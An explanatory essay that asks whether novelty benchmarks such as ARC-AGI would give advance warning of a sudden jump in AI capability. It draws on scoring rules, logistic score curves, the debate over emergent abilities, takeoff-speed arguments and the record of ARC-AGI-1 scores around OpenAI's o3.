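# Whether novelty benchmarks would give advance warning of a sudden jump in AI capability

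## Novelty benchmarks and what would count as a warning

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, which AI developers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks draw on school subjects, professional exams or programming, and the training data of a system trained on much of the internet already includes a great deal of similar material. A novelty benchmark uses problems that should not be in a system's training data, and is meant to measure learning and abstraction more than stored knowledge. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence). The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded in 2024, has since released two harder versions.

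Novelty benchmarks are meant to measure how far AI is from learning the way a person does. They might also give warning of a capability jump, meaning a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend would predict for the same period. A jump could show up in scores on unfamiliar problems before it affected anything outside the laboratory that produced it. Whether anyone would see it there in time to act depends on what the tests measure, who gets the results, and when they get them.

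### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to judging a system by its skill at a task, because developers can raise that skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. With enough chess knowledge or recorded games, a program can play chess as well as its developers like without becoming any better at learning checkers. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it knows before it starts), its experience (the practice it gets) and the generalization difficulty of the tasks (how far they differ from that practice). For each task, his formal definition divides generalization difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, the one that needed fewer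 examples is more intelligent.

The problems therefore have to be new to both the system and the people who built it. A developer who knows what is coming can write the solution in by hand or generate a million similar practice problems, and the score then reflects the developer's cleverness. The test also has to avoid favoring people or machines because of what they already know. For this reason, ARC-AGI problems require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the persistence of objects, simple counting and elementary geometry. They involve no language or facts about the world.

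This definition excludes much of what could make an AI system consequential. For example, a company might make its model far better at finding security holes by training it on a million of them. On Chollet's account, the model would have gained a lot of skill but perhaps no intelligence, and its score on a novelty benchmark need not change.

### A puzzle and a game

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles. The solver sees typically two to five worked examples, each pairing a colored "before" grid with an "after" grid. The solver must then draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, without being told the rule that turns one into the other. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the "before" grid contains a rectangular frame with holes in it and some colored shapes of the wrong size. The solver must crop the picture to the frame, rescale the shapes,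 and fit each into the hole that matches it. A child could carry out any of these steps, but it is hard to work out from a handful of examples that all of them apply at once.

People manage this fairly well. When the foundation tried its candidate puzzles on about 400 people, they took a median of 2.2 minutes to solve a grid, and 75% of attempts at the puzzles it kept succeeded. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page, each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people within two tries. That is the basis for calling the test fully solvable by humans, though an ordinary person taking the whole test would miss a fair number of puzzles. LeGris and Vong (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 and found an average of 76.2% correct on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles.

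ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces puzzles with small video games. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors, a few possible actions, and a new picture after each action. An AI system is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. It has to find out what the actions do, which object it controls, and what counts as winning. The games have four-character codes for names because a descriptive name might contain a hint.

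In the game ls20, the player moves around a map using four direction buttons. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a map with an exit door and an object that changes the shape of a key, which must have the right shape to open the door. The second level adds pickups that refill a shrinking supply of steps, the third makes the key's color matter too, and by the end the player can see only part of the map. The only feedback is that the next level appears, or that the steps run out and the level restarts. A player therefore spends some actions finding out how the game works and the rest winning it. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (ARC Prize, 2025) calls these exploration and execution.

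Banwait's *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the first level of the game ls20 as a tutorial with a human baseline of about 10 actions. The later levels are harder. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 6 of 13 first-time players finished all seven levels, and five of the others completed two or fewer. All ten players of the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished sp80. Across the 25 games for which ARC Prize released human data, players finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

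That figure seems at odds with the headline in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans score 100%. The headline means that, for every game, at least two testers out of a panel of around ten finished it, not that a typical person would. An observer who plans to raise the alarm when AI "reaches human level," and who takes that to mean 100%, has set the threshold well above the typical first-time player's performance.

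### Turning play into a score

For the grid puzzles the score is simply the share solved. ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency too, in keeping with Chollet's definition, and uses the number of actions as its measure. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level, where *h* is the number of actions the median human needed and *a* is the number the AI took:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

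Only moves in the game count as actions. A system may reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. An AI that matches the human baseline of 10 actions gets 100% for the level. If it takes 20 actions it gets 25%, and if it takes 100 it gets 1%. (The formula printed in the technical report puts the 1.15 inside the square, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the report's own prose and the current documentation both set the ceiling at 1.15.)

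The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number. An unfinished level scores zero. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. Suppose a system completes the first four levels, matching the human baseline on level 1 but taking twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3 and three times as many on level 4. Its weighted total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.44, or about 2.7, so it scores about 13% for the game despite completing two thirds of the levels. A second rule would have limited its score to 10/21, or 48%, however efficiently it had played, because it did not finish the two levels with the most weight.

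A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that a system cannot complete the games. To save money, the foundation planned to stop a run once the system had used five times the human number of actions on a level. A system that finished every level of every game just inside that limit would score about 4%.

The scoring rule has also changed. ARC Prize originally took the second-best human player as the baseline and capped each level at 100%. In April 2026 it moved to the median player and the 115% cap, because a single lucky human run could set an unfairly hard standard. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point, but it shows that a curve can move while the systems stay the same.

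### Who has seen the problems

Problems become less novel with exposure, so ARC Prize sorts them by who has had access to them. Anyone can download the public set, which includes 25 games for ARC-AGI-3 and 1,000 training puzzles and 120 evaluation puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. High scores on public problems prove little. To show this, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves.

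The semi-private set (55 games in ARC-AGI-3, 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2) is unpublished, but to score a commercial model the testers have to send the problems to the company's servers. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain this data, and acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible over time. Its official leaderboard scores come from this set. ARC Prize shares a private set of the same size with only a very small number of trusted parties and uses it to decide its prize competition, where entries run without an internet connection.

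A company's announced score on the public games gives outsiders only a rough idea of how its system would do on games that nobody could have prepared for. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones. The current policy, however, says that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, and it treats a gap of up to 15 percentage points between a system's scores on those two sets as normal.

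### Four dates

"Would this benchmark have warned us?" has no answer until one says whom it would have warned, and how long before what. Four dates make the question definite:

- (a) the capability first exists in a laboratory
- (b) a test shows it to the laboratory
- (c) the result is public
- (d) the first serious effects occur

Lead time is the time from when a signal reaches someone who can act on it to the first serious effects of the new capability. The laboratory's lead time is therefore *d* minus *b*, and the public's is *d* minus *c*.

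In an invented example, a company finishes training a model on March 1. The model is much better than its predecessors at breaking into computer networks, but nobody knows this yet. On March 22 the company runs a novelty benchmark, and the model gets a startling score. The company releases the model and publishes the score on June 10. On August 1 criminals use the model to shut down a hospital system. The table gives lead times in days for this case and three variations.

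| Case | (b) Laboratory sees it | (c) Public sees it | (d) Serious effects | Laboratory's lead time | Public's lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told | March 22 | June 10 | August 1 | 132 | 52 |
| An outside tester publishes the score 30 days after release | March 22 | July 10 | August 1 | 132 | 22 |
| The company runs no test before release day | June 10 | June 10 | August 1 | 52 | 52 |
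| The model causes serious harm while in use inside the company | March 22 | June 10 | May 20 | 59 | −21 |

The 30 days in the second row match ARC Prize's policy for models it tests before release, which is to publish the result no later than 30 days after the release. The last row concerns internal deployment, where a company uses a model it built before or without releasing it publicly. The effects of internal deployment can begin before any score is public, which makes the public's lead time negative however good the test is.

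All of these dates are less exact in practice than in a table. Capabilities usually grow gradually, so (a) depends on where one draws the line, and often we can tell only that an ability was missing from one version of a model and present in the next. Date (a) can even fall after release, if someone outside the company gets more out of the model than its makers did by finding a better harness (the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and permitted actions). For (d), an analyst should decide what counts as a serious effect before looking at the record, because otherwise it is too easy to pick an effect that makes the benchmark look prescient or useless.

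The number of days matters because some responses take much longer than others. As a rough guide, a company can train and test a new filter against misuse in weeks. Making the computers that hold a model secure against a determined thief takes months or longer because it involves hardware, staff and suppliers. Legislation can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024. In the first row of the table, the laboratory has time for the filter and part of the security work. The public has 52 days, which is enough for a legislature to hold a hearing but probably not to pass a law.

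### Indicators, misses and false alarms

Economists classify indicators by when they turn relative to the economy as a whole. Leading indicators, such as building permits, tend to turn before it, coincident indicators, such as industrial production, turn with it, and lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, turn afterwards. The same terms apply to AI if we specify a reference event, which here is date (a), the arrival of the capability. A leading indicator moves before the capability exists, as spending on a very large training run might. A coincident indicator moves when the capability arrives, and a lagging indicator, such as revenue or employment figures, moves only once people have put it to use.

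A coincident indicator can still give a useful warning, because a capability takes time to have effects. In the invented example, the benchmark detected the capability three weeks after it appeared, and the laboratory still had 132 days' warning. However, a coincident indicator cannot help anyone who needed to act before the model was trained.

A benchmark can hardly give advance warning of the ability it directly tests, since there has to be a system to test. It could give advance warning of a later ability if the one it measures is a precursor. ARC Prize has described its own tests both as predicting breakthroughs and as registering them when they arrive. In its launch announcement for ARC-AGI-3, it wrote that the earlier versions "predicted and tracked" major breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents. In the technical report, which came out at about the same time, it credited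 them with "signaling and quantifying the arrival" of those advances. The difference could amount to a year or more of lead time, and determining which description fits requires the dated scores.

An indicator can fail in two ways. One is a missed warning, in which a capability jump has serious effects before any signal reaches the people who needed it. The same event can be a missed warning for the public and a timely warning for the laboratory, as in the last row of the table. A warning may be missed because the test doesn't measure the new kind of capability, or because the scoring rule compresses large differences in ability into a few points near zero. It may also be missed because people never ran the test or kept the result to themselves.

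A false alarm is a signal that doesn't reflect a jump in capability. Scores can rise without a jump because test problems have leaked, a developer has trained a model on thousands of imitations of them, or someone has changed the harness or the scoring rule. An alarm can be correct even if no harm follows. If the invented company had seen its score in March, fixed the problem and released a safer model, there would have been no attack in August, but the alarm would still have been correct.

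Anyone who uses a benchmark score as a warning has to choose a threshold, and a higher threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase missed warnings. Chollet and colleagues advise against treating ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, which on a set of 120 puzzles means fewer than six solved, because crude tricks and luck can account for that many. An observer who follows this advice will avoid some false alarms but will also ignore the first few puzzles that a new kind of system solves without tricks or luck.

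ARC Prize's own choices also guard more against false alarms than against missed warnings. Under its testing policy, it puts every test-taker through the same procedure, partly to reduce "false-positives of AGI progress." It relies on a single run costing at most $10,000, and by default it gives the model no extra tools, such as the ability to run code. This is sensible for an organization that wants to know whether general intelligence has really advanced. Someone who mainly fears a missed warning would also want to know the highest score a skilled, well-funded team could get from the same model on problems new to the model.

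## Why a test score can stay flat and then leap

AI systems can improve steadily for years while scoring near zero on a hard test, and then go from failing to passing within one or two releases. This can happen without any breakthrough because of how a test turns ability into a percentage.

### The S-shaped curve

To compare AI models that had never taken the same tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

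score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same arbitrary units. The slope α is larger when the problems vary less in difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores σ(0), or 50%.

Suppose developers release four models, each one unit more capable than the last. The table gives their scores on a benchmark with α = 4 and on another with α = 1. (The log-odds column comes into use further on.)

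| C − D | Score if α = 4 | Log-odds if α = 4 | Score if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.2% | −6 | 18% |
| −0.5 | 12% | −2 | 38% |
| +0.5 | 88% | +2 | 62% |
| +1.5 | 99.8% | +6 | 82% |

On the steep benchmark, the first model scores close to zero, the second does poorly, the third nearly masters the test, and the fourth saturates it. The models are evenly spaced in capability, but the score rises by 12 percentage points from the first to the second, 76 from the second to the third, and 12 from the third to the fourth. On the benchmark with α = 1, the same steps add 20, 24 and 20 points, which would not look like a leap.

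Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year up to late 2025. At that pace, the rows of the table are nearly two years apart. The score on the steep benchmark would take almost two years to reach 12%, then rise through most of its range over the next two.

A test's scoring rule can make the rise in scores even steeper. Under ARC-AGI-3's squared efficiency rule, a system that cuts its actions on a level from four times the human baseline to twice the baseline gains about 19 points. If it halves them again, it gains another 75.

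The equation simplifies by describing each model with a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is not how capability works. In their data, Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The equation still fits well enough that they also use it to look for accelerations in AI progress.

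### Log-odds, and the trouble with zero

The curve can be straightened out. If *s* is the score as a fraction, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*), and the equation becomes

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D)

Equal steps in capability now give equal steps on the chart. In the table, each step raises the log-odds by 4. On this scale, going from 0.2% to 1% is as large an advance as going from 50% to 83%, so plotting log-odds can reveal progress while the ordinary chart still looks flat.

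This stops working when the score is zero, because zero has no logarithm. On a test of 120 puzzles, the size of ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, the lowest score above zero is one puzzle, or 0.8%. The first model in the table would solve 0.3 puzzles on average, so it would get zero in about three runs out of four. A far weaker model would also get zero. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score 0% on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath even though the second is much more capable. If a model scores 0 out of 120, its true success rate is probably below 2.5%, but it could be any amount lower. Some analysts add half a puzzle to every score so that they can take the logarithm, but the position of a zero on the chart then depends on how many puzzles the test has.

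Scores just above zero are shaky too. The difference between one puzzle solved and two is 0.7 in log-odds, and it may be luck.

Predicting when a score will take off requires knowing *D* and α, but the data needed to estimate them come mostly from the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues found that most scores on the newest benchmarks were still on the flat part, which made their estimates of difficulty uncertain and, they thought, somewhat too high. An observer relying on those estimates would expect the leap later than it came.

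The even spacing also depends partly on the choice of the logistic function. Other S-shaped functions fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models a little differently. Log-odds are good for spotting movement near the floor, but we can't use them to prove that two advances were equally large.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether sudden jumps in language models' test scores reflect sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved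 sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better.

The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how flat scores can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason and proposed training a different type of model. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

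Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most such leaps come from how the test is scored. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%, while the average number of wrong digits falls linearly, from 5 to 3 to 1.

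When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting the corrections each answer needed, the leap became a gradual improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing rule but added many more test problems, even the small models scored above chance, which showed that the earlier zeros had come from having too few problems. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a sharp enough metric. They did not claim that real emergence is impossible.

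Wei and colleagues had already found something similar. On six of their tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers rose with scale while their scores stayed at the floor. But they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. A measure that improves gradually while the score is flat is useful as a warning only if someone tracks it at the time and knows what level precedes a jump in the score.

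Later studies found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Performance was flat at first and improved only after pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy and two continuous metrics. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks on which the jumps remain, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the formula's threshold, though most people would call the last step a jump.

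Chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this finding to when abilities appear during training, using language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for a given task. These models are tiny by current standards, and the largest ones may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a single failed training run is weak evidence of what the next run of the same size will produce.

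The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, states that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and do not yet know whether new prediction methods will help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes whether capabilities emerge suddenly as contested.

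The word "mirage" can make the issue sound less serious than it is, because some real tasks are also all-or-nothing. If breaking into a network takes ten steps and one failure ruins the attempt, an attacker whose reliability per step rises from 0.7 to 0.9 goes from succeeding 3% of the time to 35%. Because the success rate rises so sharply, a smooth measure of reliability per step would be valuable to a defender.

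Partial credit gives earlier notice only if it tracks progress toward solving the problem. ARC-AGI's grid puzzles are scored all-or-nothing. Credit for each correct cell would not reliably track progress, because in many puzzles a system could earn much of it by copying the "before" grid.

### When the method changes

Some leaps come from a real jump in capability, not from the way the test is scored. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models got much better at it when people prompted them to work step by step, whereas making the models larger had not gradually produced the same improvement. In the equation, *C* itself jumped, because a model working step by step is more capable than the same model answering at once.

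A new method can also fail on small models but work on larger ones. Wei and colleagues report that step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Another technique, training models to follow written instructions, at first worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. A laboratory that tried either idea on a small model would have had reason to drop it. The model size needed can also fall. Other researchers soon got instruction-following to work in a model with 11 billion parameters, and PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 tasks where larger models from Google and OpenAI had not.

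How much warning is possible depends on what causes the leap. If the scoring causes it, a better metric or a few easier problems would have shown progress before the leap. Capability may have been rising on trend, in which case there was no capability jump by the definition used here. If a new method causes the leap, the scores of earlier systems may contain no hint of it, even when plotted well.

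Log-odds can help to distinguish a steady climb from a sudden break after the fact. If one benchmark's yearly scores are 0.2%, 1.8%, 12% and 50%, and another's are 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 50%, both end in a steep climb on an ordinary chart. In log-odds, the first series is a straight line (−6, −4, −2, 0), but the second rises slowly from −6.2 to −5.5 and then jumps to 0. Something changed in the last year of the second series, which could be a new method, but leaked problems or a different harness would produce the same pattern. If the first three scores had all been zero, nobody could tell from the chart whether the climb was steady or sudden.

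So the chart needs other checks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if the jump still appears with a different metric, a different prompt and a different subset of problems, and if someone can identify a mechanism inside the model. Outsiders can run the first three checks on any model they can query, but the fourth usually requires access to the model's internals, which only the company has for the leading commercial models.

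### How much notice to expect

So far we have taken *C* as given, but how much notice we get also depends on how fast capability will grow. People who study AI have long disagreed about this. They call the move from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level "takeoff."

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects AI progress to be continuous. His *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so it will be built first, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would already transform the world. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within a four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year.

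Tom Davidson models AI takeoff as a gradual process that accelerates itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, early AI systems speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and near-human ones do most of the research. The early stages take slightly less time than one would naively expect, and the late stages take much less.

If Christiano is right, mediocre scores on a novelty benchmark should come before good ones, and economic effects should be visible by the time of the biggest advances. If Davidson is right, the same should happen, but with equal steps in log-odds taking less and less time, say twelve months, then nine, then five. Neither view implies that the ordinary score will rise smoothly. With α = 4 and one release every two years, even continuous progress takes the score from 12% to 88% between two releases. A flat score followed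 by a leap is therefore poor evidence against continuous progress.

The case for a rapid takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that this kind of self-improvement could produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises along with the quantity that is growing. Every doubling takes the same time in exponential growth, but in the simplest hyperbolic case each takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second ends at month 18, the third at month 21 and the fourth at month 22.5, and the formula reaches infinity at month 24. Someone who ran a benchmark every six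 months would see a fourfold increase by month 18, and all the later doublings would happen before the next test at month 24.

Genewein and colleagues expect bottlenecks to slow growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows at what point the slowdown will begin. Forecasters disagree about how likely a marked acceleration is. In a pilot study described by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. Generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

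Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who debated Christiano in 2021, doubts that the precursors will be impressive enough to transform the economy before a system arrives that can rapidly outstrip them. If he is right, scores on a novelty benchmark might stay modest until the loop starts, then reach the maximum soon after. In the most extreme version, a single insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, and earlier scores give no warning.

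Whether a novelty benchmark would move before such a loop began depends on what AI research requires. If automating it takes the ability to learn unfamiliar things efficiently, scores on unfamiliar problems should rise first. But much of the work is writing code and running experiments that resemble thousands of earlier ones. AI might become very good at this through training on similar tasks, and the loop could then start while scores on novelty benchmarks were still low, so the benchmarks would give no warning. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring the automation directly. They call how much AI is speeding up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They also want monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, and they think annual assessments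 would be too slow if AI advances quickly.

A third group places the delay between capability and its effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that advanced AI is a transformative technology, but argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than progress in capabilities will. Two of them had argued similarly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writing that in safety-critical uses the spread of AI lags decades behind invention. Bengio and colleagues report shorter delays. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely.

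On this view, a benchmark score could leap from near zero to saturation years before the economy changed much. That delay would make a coincident indicator far more useful than in a rapid takeoff, though the view implies nothing in particular about scores before the jump. The argument is strongest for effects that depend on hospitals, regulators and employers changing how they work. A criminal with a laptop doesn't need to wait for any of them, and neither does a company that uses its own model for its own research. Slow diffusion is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff inside a laboratory, and Kapoor and colleagues list the prospects of AI improving itself among the things that need more evidence.

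Suppose scores on a novelty benchmark have stayed at zero for a year. Christiano could say that the test is too hard to register progress by intermediate systems, Yudkowsky that the loop has not started, and Kapoor and colleagues that the effects would be slow to arrive anyway. We can't choose between these explanations by theory alone, because a zero is consistent with a capability just short of the threshold and with one far below it. Theory also can't tell us whether the skills that novelty benchmarks test come before the skills that would do harm, or whether the next large advance will come from existing methods or a new one. To answer these questions, we need evidence of what happened to particular tests and systems, and when.

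## The record of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from near zero to near the maximum in about five years, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 did the same in about one. We can therefore check how the scores moved around two real advances: language models that reason at length before answering, and agents that write software largely on their own.

### Five years of low scores

According to ARC Prize's history of the test, Chollet hypothesized in 2019 that existing approaches could not easily beat ARC-AGI-1. He tested this with a public competition in 2020. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The teams' entries combined solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the puzzles might be solvable by exhaustive search without much abstract reasoning.

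Language models did worse than the search programs. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had scaled such models up more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. The best score by any method stayed around 34%.

Chollet's hypothesis held up well. More data and computing power did not solve the puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on them in March 2026. But scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly rose in the same years that language models learned to write usable code, passed professional exams and gained more than a hundred million users. The benchmark therefore failed to warn of the models' effects on society. This failure was predictable, because the test deliberately leaves out language and factual knowledge, which were these models' strengths.

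### The o3 result

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (Chollet, 2024) reported its scores on the 100 semi-private puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% with six samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize has since revised its cost estimates, most recently to $26 per puzzle for the six-sample run and $4,560 for the 1,024-sample run. Paying a person to solve a puzzle costs about $5.

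Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. He did not consider o3 AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. From early tests, he thought it might score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of compute.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. Those puzzles exist for practice, so this broke no rule, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not say how much the training had helped.

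From February 2, 2025, paying subscribers could use a version of o3 inside Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports. OpenAI released o3 as a separate model on April 16, 117 days after the announcement, but it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences OpenAI had confirmed. The released o3 could process images, had less compute for each question, and had extra training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI data, though it had probably been exposed to some indirectly. The released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize gave no official score.

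The released product scored 53%, down from 75.7% in December, so the December score would have led people to expect too much of it. We can't tell how much of the drop came from the missing practice puzzles, because the model and its compute also changed.

The expensive run was more useful as a forecast of what cheaper runs would later achieve. In December 2025, ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 per puzzle, nearly a year after the $4,560 run had shown that such a score was possible. Six months before o3, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had argued that if a system can do a task at ten times the cost of human labor, the task will probably cost far less within a few years, so benchmarks that aim to give advance warning should allow expensive runs.

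### Signs before December

The table shows how language models scored on ARC-AGI-1 without help from outside programmers. The scores for GPT-4 and the two full versions of o1 come from a list by Mike Knoop, quoted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024).

| Model | Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2% | −3.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5% | −2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 14% | −1.8 |
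| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | −1.5 |
| o1 (high setting) | December 2024 | 32% | −0.8 |
| o1 pro | December 2024 | about 50% | 0 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | +1.1 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | +1.9 |

The climb in these scores was harder to follow at the time than it looks in hindsight. ARC Prize introduced the semi-private set, its official test for commercial models, only in mid-2024, so scores on it went back about six months when o3 arrived. Knoop's list came out with the o3 result, and OpenAI had released the full o1 only two weeks earlier.

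o1-preview scored 18% in September. Extending a straight line in log-odds from GPT-4o through o1-preview would have given a forecast of about 40% for December 20. A line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has no reasoning stage and solved only four fewer puzzles than o1-preview, would have given about 24%. Both forecasts are far below o3's actual score of 75.7%.

The methods people used to get high scores were better evidence. In June 2024, Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 small programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the worked examples (*Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, 2024). This scored 50% on a sample of the public test puzzles, and each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. During that year's ARC Prize competition, the best score on the private set rose to 55.5%. The leading teams used test-time training, which briefly retrains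 a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. On December 18, two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by having it write and improve many candidate programs.

All of these methods use much more computation on each new puzzle. OpenAI had built the same idea into o1 and published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with the computation used per question. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) noted that Greenblatt had found the same relationship on ARC-AGI. By mid-September, a careful observer could therefore have known that the method worked, that it kept improving with compute, and that a company with a great deal of compute was pursuing it. That was enough to expect a large rise, but not to predict its size or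 that it would come within the year.

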